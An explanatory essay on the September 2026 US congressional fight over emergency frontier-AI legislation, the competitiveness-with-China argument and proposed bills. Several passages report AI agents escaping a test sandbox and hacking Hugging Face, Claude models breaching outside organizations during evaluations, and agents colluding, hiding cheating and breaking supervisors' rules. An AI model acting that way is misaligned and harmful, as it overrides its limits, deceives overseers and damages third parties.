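# Partisan division over federal AI regulation in the United States, and the competitiveness argument against emergency legislation

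## The dispute of September 2026 and its background

In September 2026, members of both parties in the United States Congress asked for emergency legislation on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. Emergency legislation is law that Congress passes outside its normal calendar and committee process to address an urgent danger. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, refused. He argued that regulating in haste would lose the United States the race with China, and President Donald Trump held much the same view. The House then left Washington to campaign for the November 3 midterm elections, and the country still had no general federal statute on frontier AI.

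### From a resignation to a recess

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage in building a large language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." (Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks.) He suggested that stopping the race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Researchers had left both companies over safety before, but none had reached an audience this large. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according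 to the Associated Press report in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

Congress reacted within a day. On Wednesday, September 9, Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI. The term formally means a sitting of Congress called outside its schedule, but members also use it for staying in Washington until they finish one subject. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, describes other responses that day. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new federal agency modeled on those for nuclear energy and airplanes. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a Senate subcommittee was investigating the company. Sen.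 Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, invited colleagues to a private briefing on the risks.

On Friday, September 11, a letter drafted by Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, asked Johnson to bring the House back at once and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards with support from both parties. Three other Democrats, George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu, had signed by then. Solender (2026) noted in *Scoop* that Johnson had planned a vote for the following week on data centers' electricity costs but had given no sign of one on AI regulation before Election Day.

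On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said within hours that they agreed. The Republican leader of the Senate, John Thune, said he talked that night with Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about an AI bill the two were preparing.

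Johnson responded in a CNN interview on Sunday, September 13, saying that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." He wanted lawmakers to meet with the heads of the AI companies instead. Trump told reporters at his golf course in Ireland that weekend that "whoever wins AI wins," though he added on Sunday night that he was not downplaying the risks, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But by Monday he had called the alarm a "hoax" on social media and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

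The House reconvened that same Monday, September 14, with four legislative days left before the campaign. *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, describes a chamber split within its parties as well as between them. Pressure on Johnson grew over the next two days. On September 15, seven Democratic and three Republican representatives wrote to him and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, asking for immediate work on AI oversight and security. On September 16, the four who wrote the Liccardo letter sent Johnson another request to cancel the recess and hold votes, now with 107 signatures, all from Democrats. Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead, Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation*.

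The House left early, on Wednesday, September 16, after Johnson canceled the votes planned for Thursday. One of those could have embarrassed his party, because Rep. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, could have forced a vote on impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, as Shutt pointed out in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*. Before leaving, the House passed one bill connected with AI, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3. It aims to make technology companies pay for the new power infrastructure that their data centers need. The measure, as described in CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*, concerns electricity bills and does not address the safety of AI models. According to Summers and McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went*, nothing would happen on safety until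 after the election unless the House changed its schedule.

House Republicans scrapped the last two weeks of the September session on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so the recess was not a response to the warnings. Trump had signed a stopgap spending bill the day before that kept the government open until December 11, and Roll Call's *House plans quick September exit* (2026) explains that members had less reason to stay once the threat of a shutdown was gone. AI was not on the agenda even when a longer session looked possible. Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (2026) reported on September 2 that any action would probably be limited to bills that had to pass. Johnson therefore declined to change his existing plan, except to shorten it by a day. Anyone who thought the danger urgent still faced the same delay, because the House was not due back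 until November 9. It would then sit for two weeks in November and three in December, in a lame-duck session, the period between an election and the seating of the new Congress.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Coxon's warning was about the future, but members of Congress also had a recent incident to consider. In July OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The models were not supposed to have internet access. According to a letter that the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published on August 10, one of them reportedly escaped the test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. Once online, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code, and compromised some of the live systems that run its service.

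Accounts of the hack's scale use different units. Nairametrics reports two models, while the Wall Street Journal reports hundreds of agents that coordinated with one another. Both can be true because a developer can run many copies of one model at once, each as a separate agent with its own tools and task. The ten representatives were most troubled that OpenAI had, according to their letter, been unaware of the hack for roughly a week. They concluded that Congress could not rely on companies' own testing and on whatever incidents companies chose to report. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes the letter at length.

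Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised the systems of three separate organizations, also during cybersecurity evaluations. In this case, the cause was a misconfigured test that gave the models internet access from the start. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

These incidents show that two leading developers failed to contain their own systems in tests of dangerous skills, and that OpenAI was slow to find out. They do not prove Coxon's claim that people inside the industry are right to fear for human survival by the end of the decade, since the models had been assigned to hack and hacked the wrong targets. Members of the House had asked Johnson as early as August 10 for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. He had not granted the request by the time the House left in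 September, and the demand had grown from hearings to legislation.

### How Congress meets and how it passes a law

Article II, Section 3 of the Constitution allows the President to convene one or both chambers of Congress "on extraordinary Occasions." Harry Truman was the last to use the power, in 1948. Ordinarily, the leaders of each chamber decide when it meets, and they can call members back from a recess quickly. Behrmann and Yurk reported in *With no agreement on DHS funding, Congress leaves town* that in February 2026, with funding for the Department of Homeland Security about to lapse, leaders of both chambers sent members home but promised 48 hours' notice to return if there was a deal. Johnson therefore could have granted Liccardo's request, and Trump could have called the House back without Johnson's agreement, but Democrats, as the minority, could only ask.

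Passing an AI bill would have been harder than keeping members in Washington. A bill normally goes first to the committee responsible for its subject, which may hold hearings and then amends the text in a meeting called a markup. No single committee is responsible for AI. Sen. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wrote in a letter that AI crosses many jurisdictions, including national security, cybersecurity, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and workforce development (summarized in Keith (2026), *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He and Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, both asked for a select committee, a special panel that would coordinate the work. Gallego's committee would not have started until the next Congress, in January 2027.

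In the House, the majority's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor. A bill can pass by a simple majority, but leaders can also use a fast track that limits debate and requires two-thirds, which is how the House passed the data-center bill. A majority of members can force a bill past unwilling leaders by signing a petition, but the procedure is slow and takes 218 signatures in a full House, far more than 107.

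Legislation is harder to pass in the Senate, where any senator can prolong debate on most bills and ending it takes 60 of 100 votes. A majority party with fewer than 60 seats therefore needs votes from the other party. The only real shortcut is unanimous consent, which a single objection blocks. Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek it on September 16 for a "kill switch" measure that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Senate still had about two weeks of sittings remaining when the House left, according to the calendar in Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026), but a bill must pass both chambers in identical form.

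A bill that passes both chambers goes to the President, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives if all 435 vote. The Associated Press report *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (Business Standard, 2026) treats Trump's support as a requirement for any AI law. The Constitution does not require it, but the description was fair because there was no sign of 290 votes for any AI safety bill.

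Congress can move through these procedures quickly, as it did in the financial crisis of 2008 and the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, both cited by the Associated Press. Both times, a Republican President wanted the law and worked with Democrats in Congress to pass it. In September 2026 the President and the Speaker both opposed emergency AI legislation. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat active on AI policy, thought that several bills already had enough support to pass, though no vote tested this, and called the obstacle "very much a leadership issue." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on September 15 that John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, saw no AI measure ready for a Senate vote.

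### What the two parties had done before

Neither party had achieved much on federal AI regulation. President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed an executive order on AI oversight in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. An executive order directs the executive branch under powers the President already has, and a successor can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did soon after he returned to office in January 2025. Congress did not follow the order with legislation, though Biden's administration had asked it to.

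Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had formed a bipartisan working group. Its 2024 report, usually called the roadmap, recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and safeguards for it. There was little follow-up. Democrats held both the White House and the Senate that year, so the lack of a statute cannot be blamed on Republicans alone.

The House's own bipartisan task force published a 273-page report in December 2024. Johnson cited it on September 15, 2026, as evidence that lawmakers would not be "caught flat-footed." Moments later he said that the laboratories had since moved many steps beyond it and that nobody yet knew what a law should look like. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, who had led the task force, evidently thought Congress knew enough to start, and both signed the letter of the ten.

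Lieu had complained in July that he could not name a single law with "any guardrails on AI" that House Republican leaders had passed in the current term, according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). That claim is too broad, because the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But that law deals with one harmful use. No federal statute governed the building, testing or release of frontier models. There was only a voluntary security review before release, which the Trump administration had introduced in early August 2026. Its terms were still unclear in mid-September, and industry observers doubted that it had much force.

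## The case for legislating at once

Liccardo and his co-signers asked Johnson in their letter not to end the session until Congress "advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards." They did not ask for a vote on a particular bill. Their wording is looser than CBS News's description of it as a demand to stay until lawmakers passed safeguards, since a committee also advances a bill by sending it to the floor. The signers accepted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI and insisted only that Congress had to act.

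Solender reported that they gave as examples the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way for people to slow or stop their systems, and the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for developing and deploying new models. A CNBC report republished by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva also mentioned an antitrust waiver to let AI companies work together on safety. Their concerns included large breaches of computer systems and the use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, according to NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026). If Congress did nothing, they wrote, children who later read a history called "Why Congress Slept" would find its inaction "inexplicable, and unforgivable." The title echoes *Why England Slept*, John F. Kennedy's 1940 book on Britain's slowness to rearm against Nazi Germany.

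Luna wanted her special session to take up a broader subject, "AI and what the future of the U.S. looks like," according to a post on X quoted in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Her proposal mattered mainly because she was a Republican asking for the kind of session that her own party's Speaker refused days later.

### Why waiting might cost more than haste

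The argument for speed combines points made by different members of Congress. AI capabilities grow in months, while Congress takes years to write a law. AI systems have already broken into computers without permission, and the people who build them are asking for restraint. Delay is risky because some of the harms those people fear could never be undone, and even a well-written law could not repair them afterward.

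Gallego complained on CNN on September 13 that Washington was waiting for a committee and some staff members to produce a framework that might take effect "maybe three years from now. We don't have that time." Congress's record makes his estimate plausible. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, eighteen months after the House task force's report, and it was still a bill in November. AI is developing faster than that, by the account of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. He said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on September 3, that it had taken four years to get from the first version of ChatGPT to models too powerful for anyone to control properly.

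Some members doubted that Congress would ever catch up. At a House roundtable in April, Rep. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said "I don't have faith in this institution" to set sensible limits, and he imagined that ten years later "the house is on fire," according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). More days in session would not by themselves speed up drafting, but Trahan argued that the drafting was largely done. "We have legislative proposals ready," she said in remarks that Stan reported. "We just need the willpower to move them forward."

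The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents were the evidence that AI systems already acted outside their instructions. Sanders and Casar said that AI from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. They also quoted messages that investigators had recovered from OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective." The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Keith reported that Luján also cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which frontier models took unauthorized actions involving real people and organizations.

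House members read these events as warnings of something worse. Casar and the Democrats who joined his August letter to Johnson called them a possible "canary in the coal mine," as quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams. The ten representatives of both parties who wrote on September 15 were starker, warning, "The Congress may not receive another warning shot." A developer learned of its own models' break-in about a week late, which is reason enough to require monitoring and prompt reporting. The case for halting all advanced development also depends on the claim that more capable models will fail in the same way and do far more damage. These incidents make that claim more credible but don't settle it.

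Advocates relied heavily on statements from the industry itself. The day after Amodei's essay, Gallego said, "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping; help us stop this." Jeffries cited the chief executives' statements as his reason for wanting Congress to take "decisive action now so that we can slow down." Rep. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought AI was far easier to deal with than the federal deficit because everyone, "including the industry, wants to be regulated."

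*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, collects earlier statements in favor of slowing down, but two of the most prominent came with conditions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed. Neither man was asking the United States to stop alone, though a federal law could at least meet the part of Hassabis's condition that concerned American companies.

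The case for legislating at once depends mainly on the claim that some harms would be permanent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette" in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Gallego applied the same reasoning to the argument about China, saying that a fully dangerous AI would not care whether people were Chinese or American. Nat Purser, who works on policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that favors mandatory audits, made a less dramatic argument, telling AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. If she is right, waiting to regulate would make the regulator's job harder.

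These are good arguments for regulating AI, but they don't by themselves justify an emergency session. If Congress would pass much the same law in 2027 anyway, passing it in the fall of 2026 helps only if a disaster happens in between or a developer does something in those months that no later law can reverse. For example, a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it run), and anyone could keep a copy.

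If the chance of an irreversible disaster by the end of 2030 were 5 percent, spread evenly over time, the chance of one in the four months from mid-September 2026 to mid-January 2027 would be about 0.4 percent. A new law would remove only part of that risk. Given the size of the loss, someone who accepts the 5 percent figure could still think the reduction justifies a clumsily drafted law, but someone who puts the figure at a hundredth of that could not. If the danger lies mostly in later years, those four months matter less and a delay of several years matters more. Gallego's complaint about a three-year wait is therefore stronger than the complaint about a seven-week recess, unless the recess was likely to lead to the longer wait.

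Not all Democrats accepted the estimate of danger. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Luján wanted Congress to examine the warnings seriously but cautioned it against assuming that every prediction would come true.

### Three different demands

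People who called for emergency action in 2026 wanted different things. Many wanted Congress to impose modest duties quickly. Others proposed giving a federal agency power to step in during a crisis. Sanders, Casar and their allies wanted to stop advanced AI development altogether. An argument that justifies one of these measures does not necessarily justify the others.

The modest duties included testing, independent audits and incident reporting. Klobuchar said of her bill with Senate Republicans that "we need to act now and not wait." It would require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Beyer, Trahan, Lieu and Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, all said that voluntary self-audits were not enough. Even the bipartisan letter that Beyer led asked the party leaders to work with the relevant committees "as soon as practicable," which was a request for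 speed within the usual procedure. Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, later proposed that developers promptly report events such as losing control of an AI agent or the failure of a critical safeguard. With rules like these, the government would learn sooner that something was wrong, though the rules would do little to stop a disaster already under way. Congress could correct most drafting mistakes easily.

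Standing emergency powers are another way to act quickly. Congress would legislate once, and an official could then act within hours. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes such powers in two of the bills that Liccardo's letter mentioned. The FRONTIER Act would allow action before any harm occurs. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including its use inside the company, after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

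Both powers would belong to cabinet secretaries, who might never use them under a President who called the alarm a hoax. A secretary would also have to learn of the danger in time, which is hard when the developer itself does not know about it. An emergency power is therefore much less useful without the reporting duties.

Sanders went furthest, saying in the first week of December that AI development should be considered a national emergency. On the Senate floor, he called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control. In law, the President declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and the declaration unlocks powers that other statutes already provide. It would not create safety rules for AI, and there was no reason to expect one from Trump. Sanders had set out what he wanted from Congress in a bill he announced three months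 earlier.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, and introduced it in both chambers later that month. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had already proposed a moratorium on AI data centers.

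According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, a system counts as superintelligence if it has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. A system also counts if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

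The word "match" makes this definition broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which requires AI to exceed human ability. Its reach depends on what counts as a broad range and which humans provide the comparison. Crowell & Moring's account of the bill lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's models got into secured systems in July. The ban could reach existing models if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it would cover far fewer systems if they had to meet them all. The difference matters because the bill would also have the government supervise the destruction of superintelligence.

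The pause would last until a new federal regulator "is up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes." The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency advised by a board of outside experts. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as ignoring shutdown commands. The sponsors set no end date for the pause, and their summary does not define "advanced" development. They also do not require proof that a particular model is safe before the pause ends, since the new agency would review models for safety afterward.

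This gives the executive branch a lot of control over the pause. A President who disliked the pause could in principle set up the agency quickly and have it adopt weak rules. One who favored the pause, or who neglected the agency, could let the pause run for years. Experience with other new regulators suggests that even a willing government would need a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect only in January 2014.

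Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compared to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence in other countries. Without those measures, an American ban would leave foreign developers free to continue.

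### How far Democrats would go

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Companies could choose whether to follow them, as Common Dreams pointed out. Casar, also a Democrat, was responding to much the same incidents, but the ban he and Sanders proposed would allow prison sentences.

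Some Democrats also objected to a compromise. In June, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer (2026), in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, declined to support a draft by Obernolte and Trahan because it did "not meet the enormity of the moment." Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act later that month. By September, Lieu had co-signed the Liccardo letter, which listed that act among the bills Congress should consider. He and Rep. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, had also signed the letter of the ten alongside Obernolte and Trahan. They had not necessarily dropped their objections, since the letters were only calls for debate and action. But the alarm had evidently made some Democrats more willing to work from a bill they might have thought too weak.

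They also disagreed about timing. Rep. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, called AI one of the top priorities for "the next Congress," and Solender found many Democrats describing it as work for 2027, if they won a majority. That plan was sensible for a party in the minority, but it was hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counted. Gallego likewise said there was no time to wait for committees, yet he proposed a new committee that would begin in January. Schumer said on September 14, "If Trump does not act, Congress must," but that day he demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Jeffries had not decided by then whether a Democratic House would create a select committee on AI.

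The side that wants a halt gained some support during the fall. Khanna co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill and was reportedly planning his own. His bill would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that designs more capable AI) until safeguards were in place. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, backed a pause on frontier research during his Senate campaign and won. He later published a framework that would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Still, in early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas could go into a final law.

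### What earlier emergency laws suggest

During the financial crisis, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. Within a week, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets, in a draft about three pages long. The House rejected an expanded version on September 29, stock prices plunged the same day, and the House passed a revised bill on October 3. By then, Congress had added oversight bodies and required the money to be released in stages. The Treasury soon bought shares in banks instead, which the law was broad enough to allow. The panic eased over the following months, and the government eventually recovered most of what it had spent.

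Congress moved just as fast in March 2020, when the Senate passed the CARES Act, a relief package of roughly $2 trillion, by 96 votes to 0 two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The money helped households and businesses get through the shutdowns, but Congress had accepted weak safeguards against fraud for the sake of speed. The Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated in 2023 that the agency had paid out more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic loans and grants.

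These two laws give only limited support for quick AI legislation. In 2008 and 2020, the losses were visible before the vote, and members largely agreed that the remedy was money, which the government could redirect or add to as it learned more. An AI law would mostly create duties, prohibitions and official powers, and its supporters want it before the worst losses happen. They can fairly defend that timing by answering that waiting for visible losses is the mistake they are trying to avoid, but this does not make the law any easier to write.

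The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is a warning on that point. President George W. Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of September 11. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a bipartisan compromise, but House leaders replaced it just before the floor vote. One provision, Section 215, let the government obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, with approval from a secret court. The government later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which the public learned only in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the provision had never authorized this, and Congress ended the program the next month. Section 215 had an expiration date, but Congress repeatedly renewed it, and correcting the mistake took almost 14 years.

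Here, too, the losses were visible and the votes were easy to find, so visible losses do not guarantee good drafting. The risk of poor drafting is greatest where a law gives officials broad powers they can use out of public view. Among the AI proposals, this concern applies most to the emergency orders, whose value depends on terms such as "imminent catastrophic risk." It applies much less to a duty to report incidents.

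Some advocates think a pause in AI development would remove the need to legislate in haste. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, a group that launched a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. He told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, enough time to write high-quality legislation. During a pause, lawmakers could hold hearings and amend bills without worrying that new models would make the bills outdated.

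This is a good answer to someone who accepts the danger and objects only to rushed drafting. But Congress would have to write the pause into law before it had the extra time. It would need to decide which models and research to stop, and the Sanders-Casar definition shows how hard that is. A fixed end date would limit the damage from a bad definition, but it would also let opponents of permanent rules wait for the pause to run out. A pause would also need the same 60 Senate votes and presidential signature as a reporting requirement, which Congress had not managed to pass.

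## The case against an emergency session

Johnson explained his refusal on CNN on September 13, saying that with an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a blunter version from the same interview: "China will overlap us." On September 15, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he ruled out a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China." He was objecting to a way of making law on CNN and to a particular law two days later, but both times he used the competitiveness argument, which claims that regulating AI, or doing so quickly, would make the United States lose its lead.

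Trump, Vice President JD Vance and David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, made similar arguments. None of them set the argument out in full, but the best version of it starts from the permanence of a lost lead. Advocates of an emergency law said that some harms could never be undone, but losing the lead in AI might be just as permanent, whereas Congress could still pass in January a law it had not passed in September. If AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, whoever is ahead will tend to pull further ahead. The most powerful systems could then belong to a government that American law does not bind, and an American safety statute would cover only the second-best models.

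Even Amodei, who wanted to slow down, took the competitiveness argument seriously. When an interviewer asked how the United States could slow down if China would not, he called it "the toughest dilemma," according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026). He said that without that rivalry, "we could take much more time."

### How the argument entered federal policy

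The Trump administration had been making this argument since its first weeks. In January 2025, Trump signed an order declaring it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance." On February 11, Vance told a summit of governments and companies in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He mainly criticized Europe and its digital rules, but he also warned against cheap technology that authoritarian governments subsidize and export, without naming China.

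At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, titled "Winning the AI Race," chairman Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that the United States would beat China by innovating faster and that European-style regulation would get in the way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous, and that the American lead was not large. Two years earlier, he had asked a different Senate panel for an agency to license powerful models. By September 2026 he had shifted again, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," Business Standard reported.

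The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," whether at the state or federal level. But it directs a center in the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so the White House did not think that all government testing would slow the country down.

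In March 2026, six months before he cited China as a reason not to legislate in a hurry, Johnson used the competitiveness argument both against government control and for legislation. He told a forum for lawmakers and investors that the United States would win if industry was a patriotic partner and "if government resists the siren song of control," according to Fox News. That same month, he and other House Republican leaders welcomed a legislative framework from the Trump administration. Their statement, the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), said that to "beat China in the global AI race, Congress must take action."

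### Five premises

The competitiveness argument against a quick law holds only if five premises are true. The table shows how far each man committed himself to them in his remarks in August and September 2026.

| Premise | Johnson | Trump | Vance | Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes of the race are high enough to govern AI policy | States it | States it | Implies it | Implies it |
| The American lead is small enough to lose | Implies it | Implies it, but calls the lead large | Does not address it | Implies it |
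| A quickly written law would slow American developers a lot | States it | States it about strong rules | Only urges care | States it about approval before release |
| China would not slow down in return | Implies it | Implies it | Implies it | Implies it |
| Existing law and company restraint are enough for now | States it about companies | States it about existing law | Does not address it | States it about companies |

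Trump, Johnson and Vance were most explicit about the stakes. Asked whether he worried that AI could cause human extinction, Trump said he did not, but that failing to win on AI would leave the country in "a very bad position." He had earlier said the country must do "whatever it takes" to lead. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) repeated that phrase with approval in July. Johnson spoke of "serious national security implications for every American family," and Vance spoke of an arms race.

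None of them said what winning would mean. It could mean building superintelligence first, selling AI to most of the world, or having the better military systems. A given law would not affect all of these equally. A pause in training new frontier models, for instance, would delay the first, but companies could go on selling the models they already had. The Action Plan measures winning by the size of the AI ecosystem, which is so broad that a few months' delay at a handful of companies might barely affect it.

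Trump's remarks about the U.S. lead complicated the competitiveness argument. He said the United States was ahead of China "by a pretty good period" and ahead of every other country "by a lot," and he urged his followers to protect that lead and not "kill the Golden Goose." But a short delay threatens a large lead less than a small one. Johnson's warning makes most sense if the gap is narrow, and he gave no figure for it. Estimates of the gap vary, and some laws would cause more delay than others.

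The argument for keeping up the pace assumes that China would keep going if American companies slowed down, though no one in this group said so outright. Johnson even expected Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" on AI at their meeting later that month, though he rejected an international agency to regulate it. If Xi could make such commitments, American policy might influence how fast China moves.

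Khanna had tested this in a small way by writing to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies to ask them to slow down along with their American rivals. He said none had replied, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026). Their silence supports Johnson a little, but Chinese companies would have had little reason to answer a member of the American minority party, and it is almost no evidence of what the Chinese government might accept in a negotiation.

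The last premise, that existing law and company restraint are enough, depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within months will reject it, however much the race with China matters. Johnson thought the warnings of extinction were overstated, and Trump called them a hoax. Members of Congress who disagreed with the two men about China had often already disagreed with them about the danger.

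### The "DMV for AI"

Sacks gave the most concrete account of how regulation would slow developers down. Freedom Bunker, a partisan website, quotes his remarks at length and dates them to August 2026. He attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under federal supervision. Sacks said the AI version would be self-regulatory in name only, and would really be a new arm of government that tested models and approved them before release.

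He called the proposal a "DMV for AI," after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He said models would "get lined up in a queue waiting to get their test done" and American companies would fall behind. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said. He also compared the proposal to the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, which he said take years to approve new products.

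Whether he is right depends on how many models the agency can review. Suppose six developers each submit a major model every three months, or 24 a year. If the agency can handle all 24 and each review takes a month, every model comes out a month late. The delays don't accumulate, because a developer can train its next model while it waits. But if the agency can review only 12 a year, the backlog grows by 12 models annually. After two years, a newly submitted model would be behind 24 others and would wait two years for its review. An underfunded agency could easily fall that far behind, which would be disastrous for American companies.

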